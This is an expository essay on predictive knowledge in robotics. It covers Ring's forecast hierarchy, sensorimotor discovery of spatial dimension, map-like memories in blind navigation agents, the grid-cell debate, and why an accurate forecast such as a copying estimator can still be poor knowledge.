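The thought experiment makes it plausible that a designer who knows about doorways can define something close to "doorway" using touch and movement. Ring admits that the match is only rough. A narrow gap between two bookcases would also fit the definition if it led to a room.

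### How large is the room?

Ring defines his forecasts exactly, so we can calculate the effect of taking their names literally. Touch Adjacent is informally the probability that the robot can turn to something it can touch. Its turning option, like the option in Distance to Wall, has a one-in-ten chance of stopping early at each step. If a wall is directly behind the robot, the robot has to turn six times, and its chance of getting that far is $0.9^6$, or about 53 per cent. (A footnote in his paper describes this as the chance of stopping early, which is actually about 47 per cent.) A robot that knew for certain that the wall was there would therefore forecast 0.53, which an observer might take to mean that it had almost no idea.

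Ring also defines an option that rolls forward until Touch Adjacent exceeds a threshold, and suggests a threshold of 0.5. If the chance of stopping were 12 per cent instead of 10, the forecast for a wall directly behind the robot would be 0.46, so the wall would no longer count as adjacent.

Distance to Wall is $10(1-0.9^n)$ at $n$ steps, and its distortion affects the higher layers. In layer 10, Ring adds the forecasts for the left and right walls, adds those for the front and back walls, and multiplies the two sums to get Room Area. He gives no numbers for Room Area, but we can use his definitions to calculate it for a robot in the centre of a square room, and then in the centre of one twice as wide.

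| | 20 steps to each wall | 40 steps to each wall | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True area, in square steps | 1,600 | 6,400 | 4 |
| Distance to Wall, each direction | 8.78 | 9.85 | 1.12 |
| Room Area | 309 | 388 | 1.26 |

The second room is four times as large as the first, but Room Area is only about 1.26 times as large, and no room of any size could bring it above 400. Every forecast behind these figures is perfectly accurate. (The figures follow Ring's text in assuming that the robot always takes its first step, which puts the ceiling for each forecast at 10. His update equation lets it stop before moving, which would lower the ceiling to 9 and leave the ratios unchanged.)

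Room Area is still good enough for some purposes. A robot could tell these two rooms apart by checking whether Room Area is above 350. It would have much more trouble telling the second room from a third that measures 80 steps from the centre to each wall. Room Area there is just under 400, only 3 per cent more than in the second room, so forecast errors of 2 per cent could hide the difference.

An experimenter who knows the stopping rule can calculate the distance to the wall from the forecast. If $f$ is the forecast, the number of steps is $\ln(1-f/10)/\ln 0.9$, so a forecast of 8.78 gives 20 steps. But far from the wall, small errors in the forecast cause large errors in the distance. When the wall is 20 steps away, a forecast 1 per cent too low or too high gives between 19.3 and 20.7 steps. When it is 40 steps away, the same error gives between 35 and 50 steps. Cutting the chance of stopping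 to one in a hundred would help, since Room Area would then be 3.3 times as large in the second room as in the first.

### Is all knowledge prediction?

Ring's predictive knowledge hypothesis is that "All knowledge is private and can be reduced to a set of predictions" about one's own sensorimotor stream, which is a much stronger claim than that forecasts can be abstract. On this view, even "The cat is on the mat" fundamentally means that if I take certain actions, I will make certain observations.

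Ring's main example is "My keys are in my pocket". I can check this by putting my hand in my pocket, so he equates the knowledge with the prediction that if I do, I will feel my keys there. This is a convincing account of what the knowledge is good for, because a robot with an accurate prediction could use it to decide whether to leave the house or go back for its keys.

It faces Chisholm's objection if it is read as an account of what the sentence means, and Ring doesn't discuss that objection. If my fingers are numb, I may feel nothing even though the keys are in my pocket. If I have picked up someone else's keys by mistake, I may feel just what I expected even though mine are on the kitchen table.

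Ring could reply that he is talking about a set of predictions, and that I could also look at the keys or try them in the front door. But if I reach into my pocket and feel nothing, which of my other predictions I should change depends on whether the problem is with my fingers or with the keys. Those are the physical facts that the reduction was supposed to replace.

The claim that all knowledge is private raises another problem. Suppose Ann remembers putting her keys in her coat, and when she has such a memory, the keys are there nine times out of ten. Ben has just seen some keys on the kitchen table, and when he sees that, Ann's keys are in her coat only one time in ten. Ann therefore gives a probability of 0.9 to finding the keys in the coat, and Ben gives 0.1. Each forecast is as good as that person's evidence allows. Yet Ann and Ben disagree, and searching the coat will settle the matter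 for both of them. If Ann's knowledge were only about her own stream of experience and Ben's only about his, it is hard to see what they would be disagreeing about.

Ring's formal definition suggests an answer. The agent's estimate is supposed to approximate an ideal value $f(s)$, which is a function of the environment's state, including where the keys are. Under this definition, Ann and Ben disagree because the correct values of both their forecasts depend on what is in the same coat. But this explains what makes a private forecast correct by using a public fact. We could avoid that by defining predictions relative to an agent's history, as Littman and colleagues did, but the problem would return because Ann and Ben have different histories.

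Some public facts cause less difficulty. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", one of Sutton's examples, at least implies something about what an agent would see if it went there. Mathematics is harder, and Sutton excludes it from knowledge about the world because it is true in any world. Ring, however, thinks it "not inconceivable" that forecasts could eventually represent both mathematical and historical facts.

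Historical statements are a problem for him. One example from Cyc's website is "Frank Nelson appeared on *I Love Lucy*". Someone who has watched the programme can predict that she will see Nelson if she plays certain recordings. If a fire destroys every recording and written record, and she hears about it, she should predict almost no chance of seeing him in a recording or finding his appearance by looking it up, but she still knows that he appeared. She can still predict that she will remember his appearance if she thinks about it, but that prediction is about her memory, and she could make it just as confidently if her memory were wrong.

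A defender of the hypothesis could say that a fact with no consequences for her future experience is of no use to her, but she knows it even if that is true. The defender could also say that if she had been in the studio, she would have seen Nelson. This is a reasonable explanation of what the sentence means, but it isn't a forecast of what the agent would sense from its present state onward, because no option leads back to the studio at that time.

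## Can an agent discover space from its own sensations and movements? 2003–2026

Ring designed his robot's maps by hand. Other researchers have asked whether an agent could discover for itself that it moves around in a space. The agent's stream is only a series of lists of numbers, none of which has a label such as "position". If the agent has 300 inputs, each list has 300 dimensions, not three.

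*A Non-linear Approach to Space Dimension Perception by a Naive Agent* (Laflaquière, Argentieri and colleagues, 2018) traces this work to an 1895 essay by the mathematician Henri Poincaré. Poincaré noticed that when something changes in front of us, we can sometimes get the old view back by moving. If a book slides a metre away, its image shrinks, and walking a metre towards it restores the image. If the book fades in the sun, walking doesn't restore its colour. Undoing a change by moving is called compensation, and Poincaré proposed that the changes we can compensate are changes of position. An agent can apply this test to its own stream of sensations and movements, because the test doesn't require metres or coordinates.

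### Counting the ways to move

Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003), in *Is There Something Out There?*, turned the idea into a calculation. The agent starts from some situation and collects inputs under three conditions:

1. The agent makes small movements while its surroundings stay still. Let $p$ be how many independent numbers it takes to describe the resulting changes in its inputs.
2. The agent keeps still while its surroundings change slightly. Let $e$ be the count for these changes.
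3. Both change at once. Let $b$ be the count for these.

The number of independent changes that the agent can compensate is then

$$d = p + e - b$$

If moving the body and changing the surroundings always affected the inputs differently, $b$ would equal $p + e$. But $b$ is smaller when some changes in the inputs could have come from either source, and these are the changes the agent can undo.

For example, a robot can only roll towards or away from a poster, and its two inputs are the width and brightness of the poster's image. Somebody else can push the poster back or dim the lamp. The robot can undo the effect of the push by rolling, but not the effect of the dimming. Rolling changes only the width, so $p = 1$. Pushing and dimming together can change both inputs, so $e = 2$. Two inputs can't vary in more than two independent ways, so $b = 2$. This gives $d = 1 + 2 - 2 = 1$, which is correct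 for a robot that can move only along a line.

Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues, in *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, applied a more robust version of the method to a simulated rat's head with two eyes, two ears and eight whiskers. They scrambled its 90 sensor readings into 300 inputs and ran its 16 controls from 300 scrambled outputs, so the algorithm wasn't told what any input or output meant. Six of the controls shifted and turned the head, and the rest turned the eyes and adjusted the pupils and eyelids. The algorithm found $p = 14$ rather than 16 because, in each eye, narrowing the pupil and lowering the eyelid had the same effect of letting in less light. Nine lights, each free to move in three dimensions, gave $e = 27$. When everything moved, $b$ was 35, so $d = 14 + 27 - 35 = 6$.

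The answer is six because $d$ counts rigid movements, and a head in three-dimensional space can shift in three directions and turn about three axes. The algorithm could also work out motor commands that produced these movements. Random commands made the rat roll its eyes and blink while its head jerked, but the algorithm's commands moved the head as one solid object.

### What the count can get wrong

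A space of $n$ dimensions has $n(n+1)/2$ independent rigid movements, so $d = 6$ suggests $n = 3$ and $d = 3$ suggests $n = 2$. This inference works only if the agent can make all of these movements. In a paper first presented in 2012, Laflaquière and colleagues simulated a head that could turn about three axes but not change position. Its two eyes could also turn, and three lights moved over a sphere around it. The correct figures are $9 + 6 - 12 = 3$, the same result as for a robot that slides and turns on a flat floor, although the head was in a three-dimensional world.

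To tell these cases apart, the agent needs to know how its movements combine. On a floor, sliding north then east leads to the same place as sliding east then north. But when a head turns about two different axes, the order of the turns affects where it ends up facing. Philipona and colleagues reported their first successful experiments on measuring the effect of order, and they expected this measurement to separate shifts from turns.

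A different error arises when an agent can undo changes that have nothing to do with position. If the robot facing the poster could also widen its camera's aperture, it could compensate for the dimmed lamp. Then $p$ would be 2 and $d$ would be $2 + 2 - 2 = 2$, even though the robot could still move only along a line. Notes in the Neurorobotics Project's *Source code for sensorimotor_dependencies.organisms*, which reimplements the 2003 method, describe the same problem for a simulated creature that controls its own pupils in changing light. The error did not affect the rat because its lights moved but never changed in brightness.

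So $d$ is the number of changes that an agent can undo, and calling it the dimension of a space or of a set of movements requires knowing more about the agent. *Space as an invention of biological organisms* concludes more boldly that a notion of space requires only compensable changes, not a physical space. The rat, for example, had no space around it, only equations in a computer. But the equations were written for three dimensions, so anyone who read them could check the algorithm's answer. An agent that discovers this structure has learned something true about what produces its inputs, whatever their source is made of.

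The method is also fragile. The linear version that Laflaquière and colleagues tested performed well when the largest movements were a millionth of a degree, but it got steadily worse as the movements grew. A standard non-linear method did not depend on the size of the movements, but it never got $p$ or $b$ right. They therefore also had to change how the head explored. A sample run in the Neurorobotics Project's notes gives $10 + 5 - 11 = 4$ where the theory predicts 6. The run estimated $e$ as 5, although three lights moving freely should have given 9.

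### From a count to a map

An agent can know that there are six ways to move without knowing which positions are close together or how far apart they are. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz (2019), in *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction*, looked for this structure in networks trained only to predict. One simulated agent was a jointed arm, fixed to a base in a room full of random objects, with a small camera at its end. The network received the current camera image, the arm's current posture and a new posture, and had to predict the next image. It first converted each posture into a code of three numbers. The training did not reward codes for resembling the camera's position.

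A second agent moved a sensor over a grid and could reach each position with five different motor settings. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz trained networks on both agents in three conditions, 50 times each, and compared the networks' codes with the true positions.

| What the surroundings did | What the code captured |
|---|---|
| Moved while the sensor was moving | No spatial structure on the grid; a rough layout in the room |
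| Never moved | Which positions are next to each other |
| Moved only between the sensor's movements | Which positions are next to each other, and regular spacing |

The first row is the failure case, in which the room shifts at random while the arm is moving. The new posture then doesn't determine the new image, so the pairing offers nothing spatial to learn. The arm's networks learned a rough layout anyway, because the room had walls. A camera extended to the right could not capture what was at the far left, so each posture had its own typical range of images. The effect disappeared in the grid, which had no edges.

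When the surroundings stayed still, the networks learned the topology of the space, meaning which positions are neighbours regardless of distance. They could learn this because small movements of the camera cause small changes in the image, and postures that put the camera in the same place always give the same image. In the room, however, a network could give two distant places the same code if they looked alike, as the robot with two blue doors did in its forecast.

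Moving the room also helps with learning distance, though the reason is less obvious. If somebody moves the wall back from 2.0 m to 2.4 m, the earlier robot, which covers 0.10 m per step on bare floor and 0.08 m on carpet, can restore its old view with four steps on bare floor or five on carpet. Because both undo the same change, the robot can learn without a tape measure that they cover the same distance, whereas comparing step counts alone would have misled it. In the experiment, a network that represents equal distances as equal differences in its code can reuse what it learned about one pair of postures to predict the result of another.

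Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz measured the spacing of the networks' codes only after fitting the codes to the true positions with a linear regression, which can stretch or slant a whole code. A code that used three units for a metre sideways and one for a metre forwards would still have got a perfect score. They write in a footnote that such transformations preserve ratios of distances, but that holds only for distances in the same direction. The networks therefore learned that one metre forwards equals another, but the test can't show that they learned that a metre forwards equals a metre sideways.

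An agent could compare sideways and forward lengths by turning, since a turn rotates one into the other. The camera in these experiments always faced the same way, and the first extension Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz proposed was to add rotations. *Learning agent's spatial configuration* (Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues, 2018) had already tested a simulated arm that turned its sensor, and found that the structure the arm learned had the shape of a plane, for the sensor's position, combined with a circle, for its orientation.

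### Finding a way through a house without sight

All these agents sat on a fixed base or made tiny movements. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train agents to cross simulated copies of real houses and reach a point such as "5 m north and 2 m west of where you started". An agent could move forward 0.25 m, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop, and it succeeded if it stopped within 0.2 m of the goal. It had no camera or sense of touch. Its memory was a recurrent network, which combines each new input with what it has kept from earlier ones. The network was general-purpose, with no part designed to hold a map.

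In unfamiliar houses, these agents reached the goal 95.1 per cent of the time. They scored 62.9 for efficiency, on a scale where a failure counts as zero and the shortest possible route as 100. A sighted agent trained by other researchers on more data succeeded about as often, at 94.0 per cent, but scored 83.0 for efficiency. A simple program that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits scored 46 for efficiency, even when it was told which way to turn at each wall.

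Wijmans and colleagues showed in two tests that memory mattered. In the first, an agent limited to its latest observation almost never reached the goal, and performance improved as its memory was extended, up to about a thousand steps, or 89 m of travel. In the second, they copied the final memory of an agent that had reached the goal into a new agent placed at the start. This new agent had learned to navigate with such transplants but had never been in the house. It scored 85.0 for efficiency and skipped detours that the first agent had made. The memory worked equally well for the return journey, which a list of past actions would not obviously explain.

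The rise from 62.9 to 85.0 overstates what the memory contributed. Wijmans and colleagues also gave some second agents an empty memory, and others the memory of an untrained network that had been led along the same route. Second agents given the real memory scored 13 points higher than either group, so those groups must have scored about 72 without any useful memory. The memory therefore accounts for 13 of the 22 points, which is still a large effect.

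They also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the memory, marking where an agent could walk. They scored each plan by dividing the area it shared with the true plan by the total area the two covered. The average was 32.5 per cent, against 12.5 per cent for plans drawn from the untrained network's memory. Two shapes of equal size that share half their area score 33 per cent, so the plans were rough. Some showed a second wall parallel to one the agent had followed, which was often correct because the agent was in a corridor. But the agent may never have gone near the second wall. The drawing network had been trained on many houses and could add the wall based on what corridors are usually like, so a plan may include walls that aren't in the agent's memory.

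The memory was also incomplete. Wijmans and colleagues were worse at recovering an agent's earlier positions on detours that had looped back on themselves. The agent mostly keeps what helps it get from the start to the goal, so it would be an overstatement to say that it remembers the house. They found no conclusive evidence that they could recover a floor plan from the memories of sighted agents, and they suspect that sight allows simpler strategies. Good navigation is therefore not enough to show that an agent has a readable map inside it.

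These agents did not discover space in Philipona's sense. At every step, a sensor gave them their position and heading relative to the start, in metres, and their movements had no random error. Carpet could not have misled them, because the sensor measured how far they had actually moved. They still had to discover the arrangement of obstacles. They also learned to detect collisions, presumably from trying to move forward and finding that their position had barely changed. A simple classifier could identify collisions from their memory with 98 per cent accuracy.

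### The dispute over grid cells

Some researchers have looked for signs of spatial knowledge inside neural networks. Rats have neurons called grid cells, each of which fires at many places that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues reported units with similar patterns in a network trained to keep track of position from its own movements, a task called path integration. According to Wijmans and colleagues, Banino's team also showed that this representation helped an agent to navigate. The similarity suggests, but does not establish, that a system that learns where it is will discover the same solution as the rat.

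Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete challenged this conclusion in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained large numbers of networks with different designs on path integration. Each network learned to match an output, called a training target, that encoded position, and there are many ways to encode position. Almost all of the networks solved the task, but almost none developed grid-like units unless the experimenters had chosen and tuned the targets in a way that produced them. Even those units lacked important properties of the rat's grid cells.

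If that is right, a grid pattern may reveal more about the training target than about what path integration requires. The other networks also solved the task, so the finding doesn't show that they failed to represent position. Resemblance to the brain is therefore poor evidence of whether a network represents position. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz had raised a more basic problem in 2019. A network that learns to output its position has received the objective description from its trainer, so finding position inside it doesn't show that it derived space from experience.

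Researchers still disagree about what grid cells are for. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question? (2026)*, a review of theories of their function, cites work that explains them by prediction and other work that explains them by the preservation of distances.

### Left and right, or north and south

Some recent work goes back to agents that get no coordinates. *World structure emerges from inferring basic actions for goal-directed behavior* (Haimerl et al., 2025), a conference poster, describes networks that turn the agent's current state and its goal into two points in an internal space, and work out what to do from the difference between them. The internal space came to reflect the layout of the surroundings, though the training data contained no explicit map. This happened particularly when actions were relative to the agent's body, such as "turn left", rather than to the surroundings,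 such as "go north". The result suggests that first-person data can be the better source for an objective layout. But taking the difference between two points already favours an internal space with regular directions, so the designers had supplied part of the structure.

Wernsdorfer and Schmid (2014), in *Grounding Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Models for Knowledge Transfer*, pointed out an advantage of first-person data. Suppose an agent learns to walk along a corridor, and then somebody makes the corridor longer. If its inputs are coordinates, it has never met the new positions, so it has to learn what to do there and discover that they are like the old ones. If its inputs are the four cells around it, the new part looks just like the old one, and what it learned before still works. The disadvantage of first-person data is the perceptual aliasing that Whitehead and Ballard described,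 in which different places look the same and the agent has to discover which ones are different.

### Would agents with different bodies agree?

Two agents with different senses should find the same number of compensable changes. Philipona and colleagues proved that the transformations that leave an agent's inputs unchanged don't depend on how its sensors encode the world, provided that the sensors give access to the same information. They compare this to an unknown light sensor near a single lamp. The readings depend on the sensor, but any sensor gives equal readings at equal distances from the lamp. Differences in how the agents can move are more likely to change the number they find, as in the case of the head that could turn but not shift.

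Two robots that can make the same kinds of movement, one covering 0.10 m per step and the other 0.20 m, can agree about which places are neighbours. If each has also learned to compare lengths in different directions, they can agree about proportions. The first robot puts two walls at 20 and 40 steps, and the second puts them at 10 and 20, so both find that one wall is twice as far away as the other. Neither can work out that the walls are 2 m and 4 m away, because its stream would be the same if everything were twice the size.

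The robots could convert between their maps if they had something in common to measure. If both maps have correct proportions, one shared length is enough. For example, if 20 of the first robot's steps equal 10 of the second's, the second robot should halve every number the first one gives it. If each map might also be stretched or slanted, as in the experiments of Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz, they would need three landmarks that don't lie in a straight line, because converting between two flat maps then involves six unknown numbers and each landmark supplies two equations. The robots would also have to know that they were referring to the same landmarks, which neither could establish from its own sensations and movements. Converting steps to metres would take one more measurement, by someone with a metre rule, and the robots would have to get the word "wall" from someone who already uses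 it.

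## An accurate prediction can still be poor knowledge, 2018–2023

A robot that learns thousands of forecasts needs a way to decide which to rely on. Sutton wanted robots to check forecasts against their own experience, which suggests keeping the ones with the smallest errors. In a series of papers beginning in 2018, Alex Kearney, Patrick Pilarski and their colleagues at the University of Alberta argued that this rule can favour a forecast that predicts nothing.

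### Two forecasts of an elbow

In *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, Kearney and Pilarski compare two forecasts learned from recordings of a person using a robot arm to handle objects. Both predict the elbow motor's angle over roughly the next 2.5 seconds, and both were learned by the same method with the same settings. They differ only in their features, the quantities a program computes from its inputs to form the agent state.

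Kearney and Pilarski compared two forecasts of an elbow's angle by return error, which measures how far each estimate is from the signal's later values. One forecast rose and fell before the angle did. The other came from a copying estimator, which repeats the signal's latest value instead of predicting, so it only followed the angle. The copying estimator had the lower error, both from moment to moment and over the whole trial. Yet it would be of little use to the controller of an artificial arm, which can already read the elbow's present angle from a sensor.

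Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020), in *What's a good prediction?*, show the same thing with a drawing of a signal that switches on and off, as a bumper does. We can put numbers on it. Suppose the signal is 0 up to step 10, 1 from step 11 to step 20, and 0 afterwards. The forecast has a discount of 0.3, as in their drawing, so each further step into the future counts 0.3 times as much as the one before. (Ring's one-in-ten chance of stopping early works like a discount of 0.9.) Multiplying by 0.7 keeps the result between 0 and 1:

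$$g_t = 0.7\,(c_{t+1} + 0.3\,c_{t+2} + 0.3^2\,c_{t+3} + \cdots)$$

Let the imperfect predictor always give half the correct value, and let the copying estimator give the current signal.

| Step | Signal | Correct forecast | Imperfect predictor | Copying estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 11–17 | 1 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.49–0.50 | 1 |
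| 18 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 19 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total error over all steps | | 0 | 5.00 | 2.86 |

The copying estimator wins easily, although it is as wrong as it could be at steps 10 and 20, just before the signal changes. If the signal is contact with a wall, a robot that brakes when its forecast reaches 0.4 will brake before contact with the imperfect predictor and after contact with the copying estimator. (Kearney and colleagues' own version repeats the value from one step earlier. It would total 4.86 here and still win.)

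This depends largely on the length of the pulse. Copying has a total error of about 2.86 for any pulse longer than a few steps, because nearly all of its error comes at the two ends. The imperfect predictor's error grows with every step of the pulse. Even a predictor that was only 10 per cent too low would have a larger total error than copying once the pulse lasted 29 steps.

Return error measures how accurate the estimates are as given, not how much information they carry. A second learner could get the exact correct forecast by doubling the imperfect predictor's output, but no similar correction would work for the copying estimator, which gives 0 at both step 1 and step 10.

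None of this shows that a copying estimator can beat a correct forecast. In the example, a correct forecast has no error, so the result concerns how we rank imperfect estimators. In a world with some randomness, even the correct forecast will have errors, but no other estimate based on the same state has a lower average squared error. This does not hold for absolute error, which Kearney and Pilarski reported for the arm. If a door is open one time in ten, the correct forecast of 0.1 has an average absolute error of 0.18, while always forecasting 0 has an error of only 0.10. The average squared errors are 0.09 for the correct forecast and 0.10 for always forecasting 0.

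### Forecasts as justified true beliefs

Philosophers have often analysed knowledge as justified true belief. Kearney and Pilarski set belief aside and ask what would make a forecast true and justified. They treat a forecast as true to the extent that it matches the observed return. Justification is supposed to exclude luck, such as when a stranger correctly guesses the way to a café. One popular proposal is that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable source. For a forecast, that would mean a source that is usually accurate.

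They reject this proposal using a story that Alvin Goldman published in 1976. A man drives through a district full of barn façades, painted fronts with nothing behind them, and happens to look at the one real barn. He correctly believes that it is a barn, but most people hesitate to say that he knows it. His reliability depends on which area is counted. Suppose his county has one real barn and nine façades, and each of 99 other counties has ten real barns and no façades. When he sees something that looks like a barn, he is right 10 per cent of the time in his own county and 99.1 per cent of the time across all hundred.

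Kearney and Pilarski argue that forecasts have the same problem. A random guess can be perfect at a single step, so we have to average accuracy over more of the agent's experience. Nobody can test a robot in every possible state, and they find nothing in the world that determines which states we should test. The designer who decided whether $W$ included the carpet faced this choice too.

This is a good argument against stating a forecast's accuracy without giving a range, but it explains less about the elbow. The man with the barn was lucky in where he looked, whereas the copying estimator did better throughout the trial, and not by luck. The estimator is more like a weather forecaster who always says that tomorrow will be the same as today. In a place with long dry and wet spells, he may well beat a colleague who predicts the changes but gets the amount of rain wrong.

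A defender of reliability can also reply that the agent's purpose determines which states matter. For a robot that has to brake before it hits things, the most important forecasts are those just before contact, where the copying estimator is completely unreliable. But then accuracy depends on what the forecast is for.

### A pen in Minecraft

Kearney, Koop and Pilarski next asked what happens when other forecasts depend on a copying estimator. They put a simulated agent in a 30-by-30-block pen in Minecraft. At each step, the agent received 100 randomly chosen pixels from its view and one bit indicating whether it was touching something. It learned three forecasts simplified from Ring's layers: Touch, plus Touch Left and Touch Right, which were both built on Touch.

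The experiment compared two versions of the agent over 30 trials of 250,000 steps each. In one, Touch had a rich set of features. In the other, its only feature was a bit that was always on, so it had one weight, which couldn't depend on what the agent saw. The weight rose with each touch and sank afterwards, which made the forecast a copying estimator. Touch Left and Touch Right had rich features in both versions.

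Return error wasn't available here, because these forecasts concern behaviour that the agent wasn't necessarily following. Kearney and colleagues instead used RUPEE, the Recent Unsigned Projected Error Estimate, from Adam White's 2015 thesis. It keeps a running average of the learner's errors, each multiplied by the features that were active at about that time. RUPEE is high when the errors associated with a feature tend to have the same sign, because the learner can still use that feature to improve the forecast, and low when the errors cancel out.

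The one-bit Touch forecast had the lower RUPEE. Touch Left and Touch Right had slightly higher RUPEE when they depended on it, but the difference was too small to show how bad they were. Kearney and colleagues then looked at 150 occasions when the agent walked up to a wall and turned left, which puts the wall on its right. With the one-bit Touch, the Touch Right forecast indicated a wall on the right before the agent had turned, and Touch Left indicated a wall on the left even as the agent turned away from it. This is probably because the one-bit estimate stays high for a while after a touch, whichever way the agent turns, so both forecasts learn to predict another wall after a turn beside a wall.

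The experiment clearly shows that a bad forecast can ruin the ones above it. It is weaker evidence against judging forecasts by their accuracy, because RUPEE doesn't measure accuracy, as Kearney and colleagues acknowledge. RUPEE measures how close a forecast is to the best it can do with its own features. Suppose an agent can touch a wall at one step in ten, and a one-bit forecast settles at 0.1. Its error is +0.9 once and −0.1 nine times, which averages to zero, so RUPEE would be zero too. Yet the forecast is the same beside a wall as in the middle of the pen. Comparing the RUPEE of two forecasts with different features therefore doesn't show which is more accurate.

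### Looking at how the forecast learns

Kearney and colleagues proposed examining the learning process itself. Their method gives every weight $w$ its own step size $\alpha$, which sets how far each correction moves it. If successive corrections to a weight go in the same direction, its step size grows. If they overshoot and reverse, it shrinks. They then calculate

$$\frac{|w|}{\alpha}$$

for the active features and average the results. A high value means that the forecast depends heavily on features whose weights have settled down. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a step size of 0.01 scores 50. A weight of 0.02 with the same step size scores only 2, and so does a weight of 0.5 that is still changing with a step size of 0.25.

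Step sizes alone separated the good and bad versions of the Touch Left and Touch Right forecasts. They shrank in the good versions but stayed at about 0.25 in the bad ones, because the bad forecasts never settled. Step sizes did not separate the two Touch forecasts late in learning. The combined measure separated all three pairs because the one-bit Touch forecast had a small weight.

It is hard to say whether this would work more generally. Kearney and colleagues gave their bad forecast a representation that was obviously hopeless. Ranking two forecasts that were both half right would be a more informative test of the measure. A correct forecast of a rare event might also have small weights and score badly. The measure changes with the units of a feature, which caused no trouble here only because every feature was 0 or 1.

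Step sizes can be hard to interpret. Kearney's doctoral thesis, *Letting the Agent Take the Wheel* (2023), describes tests on recordings from an artificial arm with 108 sensors, four of them in the elbow. When Kearney replaced the elbow readings with strong noise, the average step size for forecasts of those readings fell from 0.00065 to 0.00037, as one would hope. But when the readings were stuck near a constant value, the largest step sizes doubled, although there was almost nothing to learn. This increase is useful for detecting a faulty sensor, but it shows that a large step size doesn't necessarily mean a feature is relevant.

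Sherstan, White and colleagues had already proposed in *Introspective Agents* (2016) that an agent learn forecasts about its own forecasts: how often it has been in a given state, how large its error usually is there, and how much the results vary. In their example, a robot forecasts the colours of the walls around it, and one wall keeps changing colour. The robot has often visited the corner beside that wall, but its error there stays high, so it should distrust that forecast. These signals would be less useful for judging a copying estimator, because its error is low in most of the states the agent visits.

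### How the fault came to light

The experimenters found what was wrong with Touch Left and Touch Right by comparing them with the actual position of the walls and the agent's actual heading, neither of which the agent knew. They therefore used an objective description of the pen to assess predictions about the agent's own sensations. Kearney and colleagues admit that they could do this only because the pen was so simple.

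But the agent could have found most of the fault by itself. After turning left beside a wall, it could turn left once more and reach out. If Touch Left had just indicated a wall there but the agent felt nothing, the agent would know without a map that the forecast was wrong. Sutton had this kind of check in mind, but it works only if the agent compares the forecast with an actual touch. In the experiment, Touch Left learned from the Touch forecast instead, so any mistake in that forecast became part of the standard for Touch Left.

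The experimenters used the objective description to choose which moments to examine. They looked at turns beside a wall, where the two versions would differ, instead of averaging over 250,000 steps spent mostly doing other things. To run the same test, an agent would have to work out that these moments were the important ones.

### Whether a forecast means anything by itself

In *Making Meaning*, Kearney and the philosopher Oliver Oxton raise a more basic objection, that even a good forecast has no meaning on its own. They rely on the work of Charles Sanders Peirce, an American philosopher who studied how signs come to mean things. They call his three ingredients of meaning sensation, perception and generality.

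Suppose you see smoke in a forest. Seeing the smoke is sensation. Associating it with fire is perception, which can be automatic. But the smoke might come from a campfire or a forest fire. To conclude that *this* smoke means people are nearby, you have to apply a general concept, such as "campfire", to this particular case, which is generality.

Kearney and Oxton find sensation and perception in a forecast. The agent's observations are sensation, and its estimate is perception because it relates those observations to an action and a future signal. They don't find generality, because a forecast averages all the agent's experiences in a given state. They say an agent with only forecasts can't tell that the wall it has just bumped into is the same one it bumped into 10 and 100 steps ago.

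This example doesn't quite fit the argument. Recognising a wall as the same wall means identifying one particular thing, whereas recognising a campfire means applying a concept that covers many things. A forecast that gives the same warning for every wall, including walls the agent has never encountered, is something like applying a concept. Kearney and Oxton consider this and reply that generalising over observations isn't generality in Peirce's sense, since it doesn't let the agent compare one case with another. They may be right about Peirce, but they concede that other theories of signs don't require generality.

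They also suggest that an agent might achieve generality by combining forecasts into a model of its environment and using it to compare different situations. Ring's robot does a little of this when it turns and moves a wall to a new place on its map. So the objection applies to treating an isolated forecast as a concept, and much less to a large system of forecasts. Even an isolated forecast can be right or wrong about what the agent will feel. But the experimenters supplied the name "wall", and nothing in the forecast makes that a better name for it than "something touchable".

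### Choosing forecasts by their usefulness

Kearney concludes in the thesis that an agent should choose its forecasts for their usefulness in making decisions and not just for their accuracy. Usefulness is an attractive standard because the agent can measure it by comparing how much reward it collects with and without a forecast.

Kearney, Günther and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Useful Predictions by Meta-gradient Descent to Improve Decision-making*, built an agent that works this way. It adjusts the definitions of its forecasts, including which signals they add up, in the direction that would have improved its decisions. In an environment where its current observation lacked information it needed, the agent found forecasts that supplied that information, and it performed about as well as an agent whose forecasts experts had chosen. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field,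 describes an earlier method of this kind, which Vivek Veeriah and colleagues published in 2019. These methods partly answer Ring's open question about how an agent should choose what to forecast.

A later experiment supports Kearney's distinction between accuracy and usefulness, but makes usefulness look harder to measure. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) studied programs that use a predictive model of a small grid to plan how to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the 12 numbers describing the grid matter for this task and six are distractions. Two models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. Programs reached the goal 97 per cent of the time using the model with errors only in the distractions, but 37 per cent of the time using the model with errors mainly in the numbers that mattered.

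Another of their models failed much as a copying estimator does. It had learned from random moves, which seldom led to the key, and its average errors were small. But when the agent picked up the key, the model predicted 0.19 for "carrying the key", and the correct value was 1. The planner treated anything below 0.5 as not having the key, so the agent never got through the door.

Wang and colleagues could tell which errors mattered because they had built the grid and calculated the best action in every situation. They tried to estimate this from data and failed. Which errors mattered also depended on the task, so an agent may later need a forecast it dropped as useless. Errors about a colour made no difference until the researchers made the colour show which of two goals was safe, and then success fell from 97 to 82 per cent.

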